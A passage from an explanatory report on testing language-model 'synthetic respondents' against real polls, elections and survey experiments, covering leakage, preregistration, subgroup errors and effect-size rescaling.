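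Reproducing a past election shows little if the model could already have had access to the result. StatSocial, a company that sells digital twins, advertises that its twins came within 0.7 points of both candidates' shares of the 2024 American popular vote. StatSocial's *The proof behind the panel* (2026) puts Trump at 49.2% and Harris at 49.1%, against actual results of 49.9% and 48.4%. It doesn't say when the simulation was run. If the company ran it after the election, the result could have been in the model's training text or in the data used to adjust the twins.

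The claim would be weak evidence even if the simulation came first, because it covers only one election, and a close one. Someone who guessed 49% for each candidate would have done about as well, missing by 0.9 and 0.6 points. The twins' two errors also went in opposite directions, so their estimates showed Trump ahead by 0.1 points when he won by 1.5. StatSocial also reports an average error of 3.3 points over 30 studies, which is more useful evidence, but it scored those against published figures from Pew, Gallup and others, so it matters there too whether the simulations came first.

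Academic tests can have the same problem. Verasight describes a 2024 article by Yu and colleagues in which a model picked the right winner of the 2020 presidential election, and its state results had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual ones. States differ in much the same way from one election to the next, so copying the 2016 results would probably have given at least as high a correlation, though it would have picked the wrong winner.

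*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) simulated the 2021 Czech election with personas and also asked the models for the result directly, a useful check on how much they had already learned about it. If the direct answer is as accurate as the simulation, the personas may have added nothing. A wrong direct answer is less informative, because a model can fail to recall a result that still influences its other answers.

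The cleanest remedy is to test on outcomes from after the training cut-off, the date the model's training text ends. The model must also have no web access, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out, or it could find the answers online. If opinion has barely moved since the cut-off, the model can still score well by repeating an old poll, which is another reason the comparison needs to include last year's poll.

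Unpublished studies also work, and they are often the best option for experiments, because the researchers can hold back the results until the model has made its predictions.

The third remedy is to record forecasts before anyone knows the answer. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) compared five major polls with predictions that researchers had collected every day from 11 model configurations during the 2024 campaign. The 2026 Senate races offered another chance to do this. Outsiders must be able to check the record, though. For *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026), the researchers froze their protocol on their own computers and published hashes, which are digital fingerprints of the files. They acknowledge that the hashes show that the files are unchanged, but not when they were frozen. The price spikes in their test had already happened, so readers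 have to trust that the researchers hadn't looked at the outcomes before freezing the protocol. Filing the forecasts with a public registry that dates them would avoid this problem.

### 6. Fix the prompts, model and measures beforehand

Simulating a survey involves many small decisions, such as which model to use, what to include in the persona, and whether to ask the questions together or one at a time. Cummins tried 252 combinations of these decisions on the 85 people mentioned above. The real people's answers to two questionnaires, one about whether the world is just and the other about feelings towards black and white Americans, had a correlation of 0.26. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so an analyst could have reported a sizeable relationship in either direction, or none.

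The most accurate combination used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 and gave 0.24. Temperature controls how random the answers are. Raising it to 1.5 changed the result to −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 gave 0.00. Cummins also reran one of the studies by Argyle and colleagues in 66 ways. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so the original conclusion depended a good deal on the set-up.

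Reporting only the best of many attempts makes a model look far more accurate than it is. Suppose someone tries 20 configurations on one question, and each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 6 points. The typical configuration misses by nearly 5 points, but the best of the 20 misses by only about 0.4 on average. Real configurations share some of their errors, which usually reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

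The best configuration for one question tends not to be the best for the next. According to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, giving the model more information about each person improved its estimate of the 2026 midterm vote but worsened its estimate of Trump's approval.

Testers can try out different configurations on one set of questions, as long as they then freeze their choice and score it once on another set. Splitting the people instead of the questions is a weaker check, because it shows that the configuration works for new people answering the same questions, while most users want to ask new ones.

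The frozen plan should name the exact model version, the prompts and settings, the weighting, what the model will be compared with, the measure and the passing mark. It should also say how to count unusable answers. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the smallest model gave invalid output 85% of the time when asked for probabilities on the values questions, and scoring only the valid answers would hide that failure.

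Preregistration means filing such a plan publicly before seeing the results. Researchers can still depart from the plan if they tell readers. Park and colleagues preregistered their core analyses and disclose that they added the combined interview-and-survey simulation later. That simulation produced their best prompted result, 72.8%, which therefore deserves slightly less weight than if they had preregistered the simulation. The interview-only version scored 69.4%.

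### The pollsters' four criteria

The AAPOR task force sorts the evaluation of any AI tool in survey research under four criteria. Applied to synthetic respondents, they are:

- **Validity:** whether the model is doing the intended task at all. It should choose answers that exist, follow the questionnaire's routing and avoid contradictions, such as a 65-year-old woman who takes birth control.
- **Performance:** how well it does the task, on measures and thresholds set beforehand.
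- **Sensitivity:** whether the conclusions survive reasonable changes, such as a reworded prompt or a different model.
- **Reliability:** whether the same procedure gives the same substantive result when someone repeats it.

Rothschild and colleagues treat validity as a precondition, because a high score on the wrong task is meaningless. The six steps above are mostly about performance. To check sensitivity, the tester can score the frozen configuration, then run other reasonable ones and publish the whole range of results. If support for the levy is 56% with one prompt and 44% with another, the council can't rely on either figure.

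Reliability needs checking for as long as the model is in use. The task force suggests periodically rerunning a fixed set of reference data. It mentions that models went from always giving a demographic group's median answer to drawing from the group's range of answers within a year. Anyone using them to track opinion over that year might have mistaken this change for growing division among the public.

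The task force deliberately sets no universal pass marks. A model can be reliable and insensitive to wording but still be ten points off every time, so passing those two checks can't make up for poor performance.

### Validating before or after simulating

A test shows how the model did on questions that people have answered, but the user wants to know about a question that people haven't answered. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman and colleagues examine two ways of dealing with this problem.

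Hullman and colleagues use the term validate-then-simulate for studies in which researchers show that a model matches people on some questions and then use it alone on related ones. They argue that this approach can't support firm conclusions. Developers of the largest models rarely publish their training data, so researchers can't rule out that the model saw the test data in training. Researchers also can't be sure that the model's errors on the new questions are harmless unless they already know what people think, in which case they don't need the simulation.

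There is an exception when the council has a fixed list of questions. Suppose the list has 200. The council picks 40 at random, asks real residents, and compares their answers with the estimates of a model it has already frozen. The average error on the 40 is a fair estimate of the average error on the other 160, with a margin the council can calculate, even if the model memorised some of the answers. Manning and Horton used a design of this kind in 2025. The design doesn't cover questions that were never on the list, and it gives the average error rather than the error on a particular question, such as the one about the night-bus levy.

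The other approach is simulate-then-validate, in which researchers use the model to search through many ideas and then test the promising ones on people. This is safer because the final evidence comes from people, but it can still waste money. Most real effects in social science are small, and models tend to exaggerate them. In replications by Cui and colleagues, models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that hadn't been significant among people. A search through hundreds of messages could therefore produce many false leads.

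The model can also discard a good idea that nobody then tests. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories publish how they used models in the search along with the final human results, which would gradually show how far to trust the models' rankings. Testing a few of the rejected ideas on people would also show how often the model discards good ones. For conclusions that must be reliable, Hullman and colleagues prefer a third approach, rectification, which uses a human sample both to evaluate the model's estimate and to correct it.

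## What tests on polls and elections show

Synthetic responses are easiest to test on polls, because there are so many human answers to compare them with. According to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, published in November 2026, two early tests found problems that still turn up. Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that personas worked much better for majority groups, especially white people, than for others. Bisbee and colleagues found in 2024 that synthetic answers varied far less than real ones, and that the same prompt gave different results over three months.

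Much of the newer evidence comes from Pew and Verasight, which both have a stake in surveys of real people. But pollsters could also sell synthetic polls if they worked, and Verasight notes that Gallup began researching the technology in 2026. Verasight has also published results that favour the method, including the ones below on presidential approval.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

In June 2026, Verasight tested the strongest synthetic poll it could build, which it named THESEUS. It starts with 1,000 adult citizens from the American Community Survey, a large census survey, so every simulated person has a real person's age, education, income and location. That survey has no data on party, so Verasight used statistical models fitted to about 15,000 of its own interviews to assign each simulated person a party, an ideology, a 2024 vote, a view of their own finances and a level of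 news consumption.

GPT-5.4 then gave a probability for each possible answer to 16 questions. For example, it might rate someone as 65% likely to approve of Trump, 30% likely to disapprove and 5% likely not to know. Finally, Verasight weighted the sample to match the census and the political make-up of its interviews.

| Question | Average miss (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Vote for Congress, by party | 1.8 |
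| Trump approval | 2.1 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deportation policy | 9.2 |
| Likelihood of voting for a third party | 10.1 |
| Federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |
| All 16 questions | 6.6 |

Even a real poll with a simple random sample of 1,000 people would miss a share near one half by about 1.3 points on average, through chance alone. THESEUS therefore did almost as well as a real poll on the first two questions.

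This is a good result, but those two questions were unusually easy. Verasight reports that party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in the answers to both. The human benchmark and the sample's political make-up also came from the same 15,000 interviews, so the simulation started with roughly the right proportions of Republicans and Democrats. GPT-5.4 mostly had to predict that Republicans tend to approve of a Republican president. Verasight withheld the benchmark answers from the model, so this isn't leakage, but a simulation with an outdated party mix would probably give worse estimates. Recent polls also already report Trump's approval rating, so there is little need to simulate it.

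Verasight prices the 15,000 interviews used to build THESEUS at $65,000 to $70,000, or about $4,500 per thousand. A new poll of 1,000 people at that rate would cost far less than building the system, so THESEUS saves money only for someone who asks many questions or already has the interviews.

The questions THESEUS got badly wrong are closer to the ones most people would want a synthetic poll to answer. GPT-5.4's training ended before the American operation in Venezuela, so its training data couldn't show how many people had heard of it. But outdated data can't explain all the errors, because statehood for Washington is a decades-old proposal and the estimate was still off by 8.8 points.

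According to Verasight, the method works when stable political identity largely determines the answer. This is plausible, but models can also learn from thousands of published polls on the same questions. Testing the method on new questions that sharply divide the parties would help show which matters more. Either explanation gives a council reason to doubt a model's estimate of what residents think about a night-bus levy, since few people have polled on it and party probably doesn't determine the answer.

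### Attempts to improve the estimates

Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Newer models, combinations of models and live news didn't help, and some made the estimates worse.

The largest improvement came from asking GPT-5.4 to reason through each person's party, ideology, voting history and media habits before answering. This reduced the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. This method may not work as well elsewhere. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* had already tested GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning, voting records and each person's view of Trump's tariffs, and the combination did not reliably improve accuracy. The estimate for one immigration question was off by 11.3 points.

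It also helped to ask the model directly what share of the public would give each answer, then move the simulated answers halfway towards that figure. Verasight did this by adding the same amount to everyone's log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of giving an answer divided by the chance of not giving it. An adjustment that moves an undecided person from 40% to 50% moves someone at 90% only to about 93%, so people with firm views change less.

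This helped most with difficult questions about recent events. But Verasight's prompt told the model to do "deep research" on the topic. If the model can search the web, it may find a published poll. In that case, the simulated people add little except a breakdown by group.

Verasight also tried to find the source of the remaining error. It found that the overall shares of the political traits it had assigned to the simulated people were off by about 3.6 points. It subtracted this from the total error of 6.6 points and attributed the other 3.0 to GPT-5.4. This probably understates the language model's part. Independent errors add as squares, which would leave √(6.6² − 3.6²), or about 5.5 points. This figure is rough, because the 3.6 comes from different questions and Verasight's weighting later corrects some of that error.

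### Questions outside party politics

Verasight also simulated 2,000 people answering 52 questions on health care, society, education, technology, daily life and politics. The estimated share of people choosing each of the 305 possible answers was off by 14.5 percentage points on average.

With about six answer options per question, those errors add up to about 85 points on a typical question. About 43% of the synthetic answers would therefore have to change to match the human shares.

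Giving every option an equal share would sometimes do better. If the real shares for six options were 50%, 20%, 12%, 8%, 6% and 4%, guessing 16.7% for each would be off by an average of about 12 points. The 14.5-point figure also excludes questions that allowed several answers, which Verasight dropped from the main analysis because the synthetic responses to them were so poor.

Models did no better on market research questions. Morris and Leff, in *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*, simulated a survey about coffee and found an average error of 19.8 points. The model greatly overestimated how many people drink a lot of coffee and buy particular brands. It also overstated the popularity of well-known brands and missed regional differences. A model trained on text could easily overrate famous brands, because people write more about them than about what they usually buy. Adding related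 information about each person's behaviour reduced some of the errors, but Morris and Leff still judged the results inadequate.

These are one company's tests of its own procedures, and another team might do better. But Verasight had already tried several times to improve the method, so the poor results don't simply reflect a careless first try.

### The 2026 midterm forecasts

Elections are a useful test because the result comes from the voters rather than another survey. They also favour the method, because party predicts votes so well. Verasight forecast 14 competitive Senate races in 2026 and froze its estimates five weeks before the election, so the model couldn't have learned the results in training.

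For each state, Verasight drew 1,000 personas from a table of 21 million kinds of people. It had adjusted the table to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, then estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. Verasight compared the forecasts with polling averages from the same day.

| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
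| --- | --- | --- |
| RMSE of the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average bias towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| RMSE without that bias | 6.0 points | 5.2 points |
| Winners predicted | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

These errors are in the margin between two candidates. When one voter in a hundred switches sides, the margin changes by two points, so the errors in each candidate's share are half as large.

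The third row shows the error left after removing the bias, calculated as in the night-bus example. It is √(8.3² − 5.7²), or about 6.0 points, for the synthetic forecasts and √(6.4² − 3.8²), or about 5.2, for the polls. Much of the polls' advantage therefore came from leaning less towards Republicans, and less of it from predicting the differences between races more accurately.

A campaign could not have removed either bias in October, because nobody knew its size yet, so the larger figures of 8.3 and 6.4 are the right ones for anyone relying on a forecast at the time. The smaller figures matter more to someone who only wants to know which races are closest, since a bias common to every state doesn't change the states' order by margin.

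Some of the shared lean probably did not come from language models. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, reports that national polls in the last three weeks had Democrats ahead by about 9 points in the vote for the House of Representatives, but the party was on track to win by about 14. Morris, who co-authored the Verasight report and also publishes polls, blames most of this gap on pollsters' assumptions about who would vote.

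Synthetic forecasts also need assumptions about turnout. Verasight drew its personas from a table matched to the result of the 2024 election, which Trump won, and its estimates for people who hadn't voted that year were among the least accurate. A change in who turned out could therefore also explain part of the synthetic forecasts' bias, but the results don't show how much.

Fourteen races are too few to show whether the polls were better at telling the races apart. If the two sets of misses were independent and normally distributed, the 95% range for the ratio of their spreads (synthetic to poll) would run from about two thirds to two, so the synthetic forecasts could be noticeably better than the polls at this or twice as bad.

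The two methods' misses were probably correlated, because a surprise in one state affects both, and this makes the comparison more precise. But even with a correlation of 0.9, two equally good methods would differ by at least this much nearly a quarter of the time. If the misses were independent, the difference between 6.0 and 5.2 would be statistically significant only after about 150 races.

We wouldn't learn much about the bias by counting more races from the same day, because a national change in turnout or opinion affects all of them. For measuring the bias, the 14 races are closer to one observation than to 14. Predicting 10 winners instead of 9 is also a difference of only one race.

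The direction of the bias varies too much to correct with a rule of thumb. In Verasight's first test, the simulated public's approval of Trump was 3 points too low and its disapproval 5 points too high. But adding a few points to every Republican to correct for a presumed left lean would have made the Senate forecasts worse.

Verasight scored the forecasts against preliminary returns from 5 November. Later counts can change the errors, but they shift both methods' average bias equally, so the 1.9-point difference in bias would remain. Verasight also simulated answers to questions in the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey that had not yet been published. Comparing them with the survey's results should be a useful test of how well the method estimates opinions on issues, where it has done worse than on votes.

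In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) also investigated whether personas could stand in for respondents to polls before the midterms. Their personas drew on CASM (cognitive aspects of survey methodology), a field that treats answering a survey question as a series of steps, such as understanding the question, recalling relevant facts, forming a judgement and choosing an answer. Presumably, they hoped a model would give more realistic answers if its personas reflected those steps.

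The website Political Science Now featured the study on 16 November, nearly two weeks after the election, so anyone using it as evidence should check when the team finalized its forecast. Even a forecast finalized well before the vote would not be fully independent of Verasight's, because the same national surprise affected both.

### Errors in subgroups

An overall estimate can be nearly right because large errors cancel. In Verasight's first test, the model put approval of Trump at 39%, only 3 points below the real sample's 42%, but it misclassified about 20% of the people who disapproved as approvers. Since 55% of the real sample disapproved, that error alone would have raised approval by 11 points, to 53%. Because the estimate was 39% instead, the model must also have misclassified roughly a third of the real approvers as disapprovers.

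Errors cancel out less within subgroups. In that test, Morris found an average error of 8 points across demographic groups. The error was about 15 points for Black and Hispanic respondents and reached 30 for some small groups.

In the June test, subgroup errors were again larger than the topline error of 6.6 points. They ranged from 7.6 to 9.6 points by education, and were 10.4 points for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. In an ordinary poll, Republicans and Democrats are among the easier groups to measure because a national sample contains hundreds of each. A user who assumed that THESEUS was also more reliable for large groups would put the most trust in its estimates for Republicans and Democrats, which had the largest errors.

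Pew tested digital twins, using a profile of information about each person, and published the results in September 2026. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) concludes that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, especially among Republicans and Black adults. The twins also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. The results depended on which AI model Pew used.

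The pattern of errors by party varied across Pew's and Verasight's tests. Pew found Republicans especially hard to simulate, while THESEUS was least accurate for Democrats. Independents had the smallest error of the three party groups in June, but one of the largest errors of any group in the Senate test. One possible reason is that the June estimates were too close to 50/50, which causes little error when independents are evenly divided. The same tendency would have caused a large error in November if independents moved strongly towards one party.

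*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026), a study from outside these two organisations, compared personas from three leading models with ten high-quality American and Canadian surveys on health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. The models' estimates for groups were less accurate than the survey's overall average applied to every group.

A model can get the direction of every difference between groups right and still be less accurate than using the overall average for every group. Suppose 62% of younger residents and 50% of older residents support a levy, and the average is 56%. Using 56% for both groups gives an error of 6 percentage points for each. A model that estimates 72% for younger residents and 40% for older residents correctly identifies the more supportive group, but its error is 10 points for each.

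The average is only available to someone who has a survey. A council, for example, might have the overall result of a small poll and want a model to estimate the result for each age group. On Ratto's evidence, the council would usually do better to assume that every group matches the overall result.

Ratto also found larger errors for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, so running several models can reveal that at least one estimate is wrong. Agreement is less informative because models share much of their error, as Zerhoudi found for country estimates.

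### Why Pew and Verasight disagree about group differences

Pew found that synthetic responses exaggerated the differences between groups, while THESEUS made the parties look too similar. The results differ partly because Pew's finding was about demographic groups. Verasight reports that THESEUS did not have the same problem with Black voters, young people or college graduates. But the Senate forecasts did understate demographic differences. Their estimates for groups had a correlation of 0.79 with those of the CNN Voter Poll, a large survey of voters, so they mostly got the direction of the differences right.

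The form of the answers could explain some of the rest. Suppose two groups differ by 20 points on each of two questions, and everyone in each group has the same persona.

| | Groups A and B, first question | Groups A and B, second question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real support | 60% and 40% | 80% and 60% |
| Model returns the most likely answer | 100% and 0% | 100% and 100% |
| Model gives probabilities halfway to 50% | 55% and 45% | 65% and 55% |

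If the model returns the most likely answer for each person, it turns the 20-point gap on the first question into a 100-point gap. On the second question, it removes the gap and makes support look universal. This would produce both of Pew's findings, although a model whose probabilities were too extreme would have much the same effect. If the model gives overly cautious probabilities, it halves the gap on both questions. Verasight asked for probabilities, so its results fit this pattern.

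Still, asking for probabilities doesn't always make groups look more alike. Chen and colleagues also asked for them, and their models greatly exaggerated how much political views affect confidence in banks.

The profiles in THESEUS may be a more important cause. Verasight assigned party, ideology and past vote with separate statistical models, each using only demographic and geographic information. Among real people these traits go together, so a Republican is much more likely to be conservative and to have voted for Trump than a Democrat of the same age, race and education.

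Separate models for party and vote can lose the connection between the two. Suppose 90% of real Republicans voted for Trump, but only 55% of all people with similar demographics did. If Verasight assigns party first and then ignores it when assigning the vote, only about 55% of these simulated Republicans will be Trump voters. GPT-5.4 would then receive many profiles of liberal Republicans who voted for Harris, and a middling answer would be a reasonable prediction for them.

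This would push the parties towards 50/50 without doing the same to demographic groups, because the statistical models did use demographics. Verasight found this pattern and called it paradoxical. Checking how many simulated Republicans were also assigned a Trump vote would test this explanation. If it is right, much of the party error came from unrealistic profiles. The 3.6-point error that Verasight measured in the traits would not reveal this, because each trait can have the right overall share even when the combinations are wrong.

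Whether models appear to exaggerate or understate group differences also depends on the questions tested. If 95% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats vote for a Republican candidate, the gap is 90 points, so a model can exaggerate it by at most 10 points but can understate it by much more. On a question where the parties differ by 3 points, there is far more room to exaggerate. Tests that concentrate on elections will therefore tend to show models understating group differences, and tests on less partisan subjects will more often show the reverse.

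In Ratto, the same three models compressed differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others. On some questions, they removed differences in reported access to services and other parts of daily life, but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race. They rarely identified which groups differed most.

The direction of the error varies with the topic, so a user can't correct a model by stretching or shrinking every gap by the same factor. The correction would have to be based on human answers to similar questions and checked separately for each group that matters to the decision.

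### How opinions fit together

Even correct subgroup estimates don't show which opinions the same people tend to hold. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 language models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. The researchers gave the models demographic personas and examined the correlations between answers. They resampled the human data many times to allow for its uncertainty.

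One of their measures was the share of all the variation in people's views that a single underlying scale, such as one running roughly from left to right, can explain. The share is high if knowing someone's view on taxes lets you predict most of their other views, such as those on religion and crime.

If 52 questions all have the same positive correlation r with each other, the first principal component explains (1 + 51r)/52 of the variance in the answers. That is about 12% when r is 0.1 and about 41% when r is 0.4. A modest error in the correlations can make a public with varied opinions look like two opposing camps, or the reverse.

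A simulated person's answers to different questions can be too weakly or too strongly related. If a model answers each question separately, only the persona's description connects the answers, whereas a real person's answers are also connected by experiences and beliefs that the description leaves out. But if the model overestimates how well party or education predicts opinion, the answers will be too strongly related. Adding party to the description might correct the first problem and worsen the second.

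A council would run into this problem if it wanted to combine the night-bus levy with a plan for cycle lanes. Suppose each has 50% support. If the correlation between the two answers is 0.2, 30% of residents support both, but if it is 0.8, 45% do. A model could estimate support for each proposal perfectly and still be wrong about how many residents want both.

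## What tests on experiments show

A council that knows how many residents support the night-bus levy may still want to know whether a leaflet would raise that number. It can find out by running an experiment that compares groups of people, called arms, who see different things. Errors common to both arms cancel when the arms are compared. A model that badly overestimated how much coffee people drink, as in the test by Morris and Leff, could therefore still pick the better of two coffee advertisements.

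The errors in the two arms don't always cancel. If a model puts support at 96% among people who haven't seen the leaflet, the leaflet can't add more than 4 points in the simulation, even if its effect on real residents is larger. A model may also respond more strongly to a persuasive text than people do, since it processes every word and many people skim. That error doesn't cancel because it occurs only in the arm with the leaflet. Real effects are often just a few points, so an error that would be acceptable in an estimate of total support can be larger than the whole effect.

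### Seventy survey experiments

The main test of whether models can predict effects is *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2026). It covers 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects.

To simulate an experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical American, the message shown in one arm and the survey question, and asked it to estimate that person's answer. They repeated this for a representative range of people in each arm. The predicted effect was the average simulated answer in one arm minus the average in another, just as in the real experiment.

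The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 for an earlier version of the archive, which had 476 effects and 105,165 participants.

In the working paper, the correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training text. If leakage (the presence of study results in that text) explained the model's success, it should have done worse on those studies. The *Nature* paper also reports high correlations for studies that nobody had published or posted by the training cut-off. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, did well too. Researchers can keep copies of these models, so they can still check the work after OpenAI has retired GPT-4.

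According to the economist Steve Bickley, who reviewed the *Nature* paper for a general audience, accuracy was broadly good across demographic groups but somewhat better for white and Republican samples. The result for Republicans is surprising because they were among the hardest people to simulate in Pew's test. It could be that a model misjudges Republicans' opinions by the same amount in both arms of an experiment. That error would lower its accuracy in Pew's test but would cancel out when the effect is calculated as the difference between the arms.

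Predicting a message's effect within each group is easier than predicting which group it affects more. The second task requires estimating the difference between those effects, called an interaction. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui et al., 2024) used GPT-4 to rerun 154 published psychology and management experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of 618 main effects, but only 47% of 138 interactions.

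Some of those failures may be due to flaws in the original studies. When an experiment divides its participants into two equal groups, the margin of error for the difference between the groups' effects is twice the margin for the overall effect. Published interactions are therefore more likely to be flukes, which even a perfect simulation wouldn't reproduce. Still, a council that wants one leaflet for older residents and another for younger ones has much weaker evidence than a council choosing one leaflet for everybody.

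### How people do at the same task

A correlation of 0.85 might be unimpressive if anyone could guess the results, so Ashokkumar and colleagues compared GPT-4's predictions with the averages of many people's forecasts. They found similar accuracy. Averaging removes much of the error in individual guesses, so an average forecast is harder to match than a typical person's.

An earlier comparison gave much the same result. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, collected forecasts of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions from 119 experts, GPT-4 and the previous model, GPT-3.5. The correlation with the real effects was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the experts' pooled forecasts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

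The officers a council asks for forecasts don't need to be specialists. *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016) found that experts forecast better than non-experts overall, but not when they only had to rank the treatments. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), a later analysis of 100 projects, found that academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but that expertise in the field didn't help. More confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. So it's better to average the guesses of a dozen officers than to use the most confident officer's guess.

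People and models also don't make exactly the same mistakes. Bickley reports that GPT-4's predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone.

### Predicted effects are too large

GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of effects than their order. In the *Nature* paper, its predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. In the replications by Cui and colleagues, only 19% of GPT-4's confidence intervals contained the original effect size, and most of its effects were above the original study's interval. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that human forecasters also overestimated effects on average, although the average forecast still predicted the results quite well.

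A consistent exaggeration is easy to correct. Ashokkumar and colleagues propose a linear rescaling, which means multiplying every prediction by the same number:

rescaled effect = b × predicted effect.

The number b is the slope of the line that best fits real effects to predicted ones in past experiments. If the line has to pass through zero, it is

b = Σ (predicted × real) / Σ (predicted²),

summed over those experiments. It makes sense to force the line through zero because it's often arbitrary which arm to subtract from which. Swapping the arms reverses the sign of both the predicted and the real effect, and this leaves b unchanged.

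The slope equals the correlation between predicted and real effects, multiplied by the spread of the real effects and divided by the spread of the predicted ones. With a correlation of 0.85, a slope of 0.5 would therefore mean that the model's predictions are about 1.7 times as spread out as the real effects, not twice. Predictions with the right spread would have a slope of 0.85 rather than 1, because an imperfect forecaster's largest predictions are large partly by chance.

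In an invented example, a council has drafts of three leaflets, each worth printing only if it raises support for a levy by at least 5 points. The model's true slope is 0.5.

| Leaflet | Predicted gain | Rescaled gain | Worth printing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12 points | 6 points | Yes |
| B | 8 points | 4 points | No |
| C | 2 points | 1 point | No |

Rescaling doesn't change the order, so a council that only wanted the best leaflet could have skipped it. But the raw predictions wrongly put B above the threshold along with A.

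The council doesn't need to know the slope exactly. Leaflet A clears 5 points if the slope is above 0.42, and B does so only if it is above 0.63, so any value in between leads to the same decision. But the slope does need to come from the right kind of test, because one measured on one model, prompt and type of experiment may be badly wrong for another. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in earlier work, models overestimated effects by 2 to 10 times.

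Rescaling also can't fix predictions that have the wrong sign or are ranked in the wrong order. Multiplying every prediction by 0.5 moves them all closer to zero, including the ones that were already too small.

### Megastudies

A megastudy tests many interventions on the same outcome, such as dozens of messages meant to get people vaccinated. This is closer to the choice a campaign or council faces than a collection of unrelated experiments is. Ashokkumar and colleagues assembled a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects (the working paper had nine, with 346). The correlations were lower than in the main archive but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

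Lower correlations don't necessarily mean larger errors. Messages designed for the same purpose tend to have similar effects, which makes them harder to rank. Suppose the errors in a model's rescaled predictions have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the real effects have a standard deviation of 4 points, the correlation is √(1 − 2²/4²), or 0.87. If they have a standard deviation of only 2.5 points, the same errors give a correlation of 0.60. The correlation in the main archive is probably high partly because its 70 experiments were so different from each other.

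A forecast that correlates only modestly with real effects can still be valuable when there are many options. If the effects of ten messages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best message is on average about 3 points better than the typical one. Choosing by a forecast that has a correlation of 0.5 with the real effects gains half of that, about 1.5 points over choosing at random. The forecast costs almost nothing, and even this small improvement could matter in a close ballot.

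### Training a model on past experiments

GPT-4 had no special training for predicting the results of experiments. Kolluri and colleagues built a dataset called SocSci210 for training models to do this. It contains 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments, all from an American programme that runs peer-reviewed studies on nationally representative samples. Each training example consists of a participant's demographic profile, what that person saw, the question and the answer.

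The best fine-tuned model started from Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open-weight model. On experiments it had not trained on, its answers were closer to the distributions of human answers than those of the original model or GPT-4o. The conference version of the paper, published in November 2025, reports a gain of 36% over the original model and 15% over GPT-4o. The preprint by Kolluri and colleagues reports 26% and 13%, and these smaller figures are probably safer for planning a project.

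These percentages are reductions in a version of the earth mover's distance, measured separately in each arm. They don't directly measure whether the model got the treatment effects right. Suppose real support is 50% without a leaflet and 54% with it. A model that estimates 60% and 64% is off by 10 points in each arm but gets the effect right. After fine-tuning, it might estimate 53% and 52%. Both estimates are now within 3 points of the real figures, but the model wrongly predicts that the leaflet lowers support.

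The same doubt applies to the paper's largest gain, a 71% improvement in the match on some arms of an experiment after training on its other arms. Much of that gain could come from learning how people in that study tend to answer that question. The arms share those tendencies, so they cancel out when the effect is calculated. Li and Ji found that realistic answers are a poor guide to accurate effects. The dataset contains the human answers from every arm, so it could be used to test this directly.

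### Field experiments and economics trials

A field experiment changes something in ordinary life, such as the wording of a tax letter, and measures what people do, whereas a survey experiment asks people questions right after they read something. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) built an automated system that used language models to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments. According to the summary in *The AI interviewer*, the system was about 78% accurate, and its weak points included complex social issues. *Simulating Public Opinion* gives the same accuracy but counts 319 experiments, possibly from another version of the study. It also reports much worse performance for some subjects, including gender, and for non-Western settings.

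The 78% score is hard to interpret. GPT-4 chose between possible outcomes instead of predicting a number, so the score depends on how different the choices were and how often the obvious one was right. The experiments had also been published already, so the training text may have included their results.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) avoids both problems. Vivalt gave models without web access the plans that economists had filed before their trials, and asked them to forecast the size of each effect. She scored the forecasts only against results released after each model's cut-off. For GPT-6 Astra, the newest model tested, those results covered 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026.

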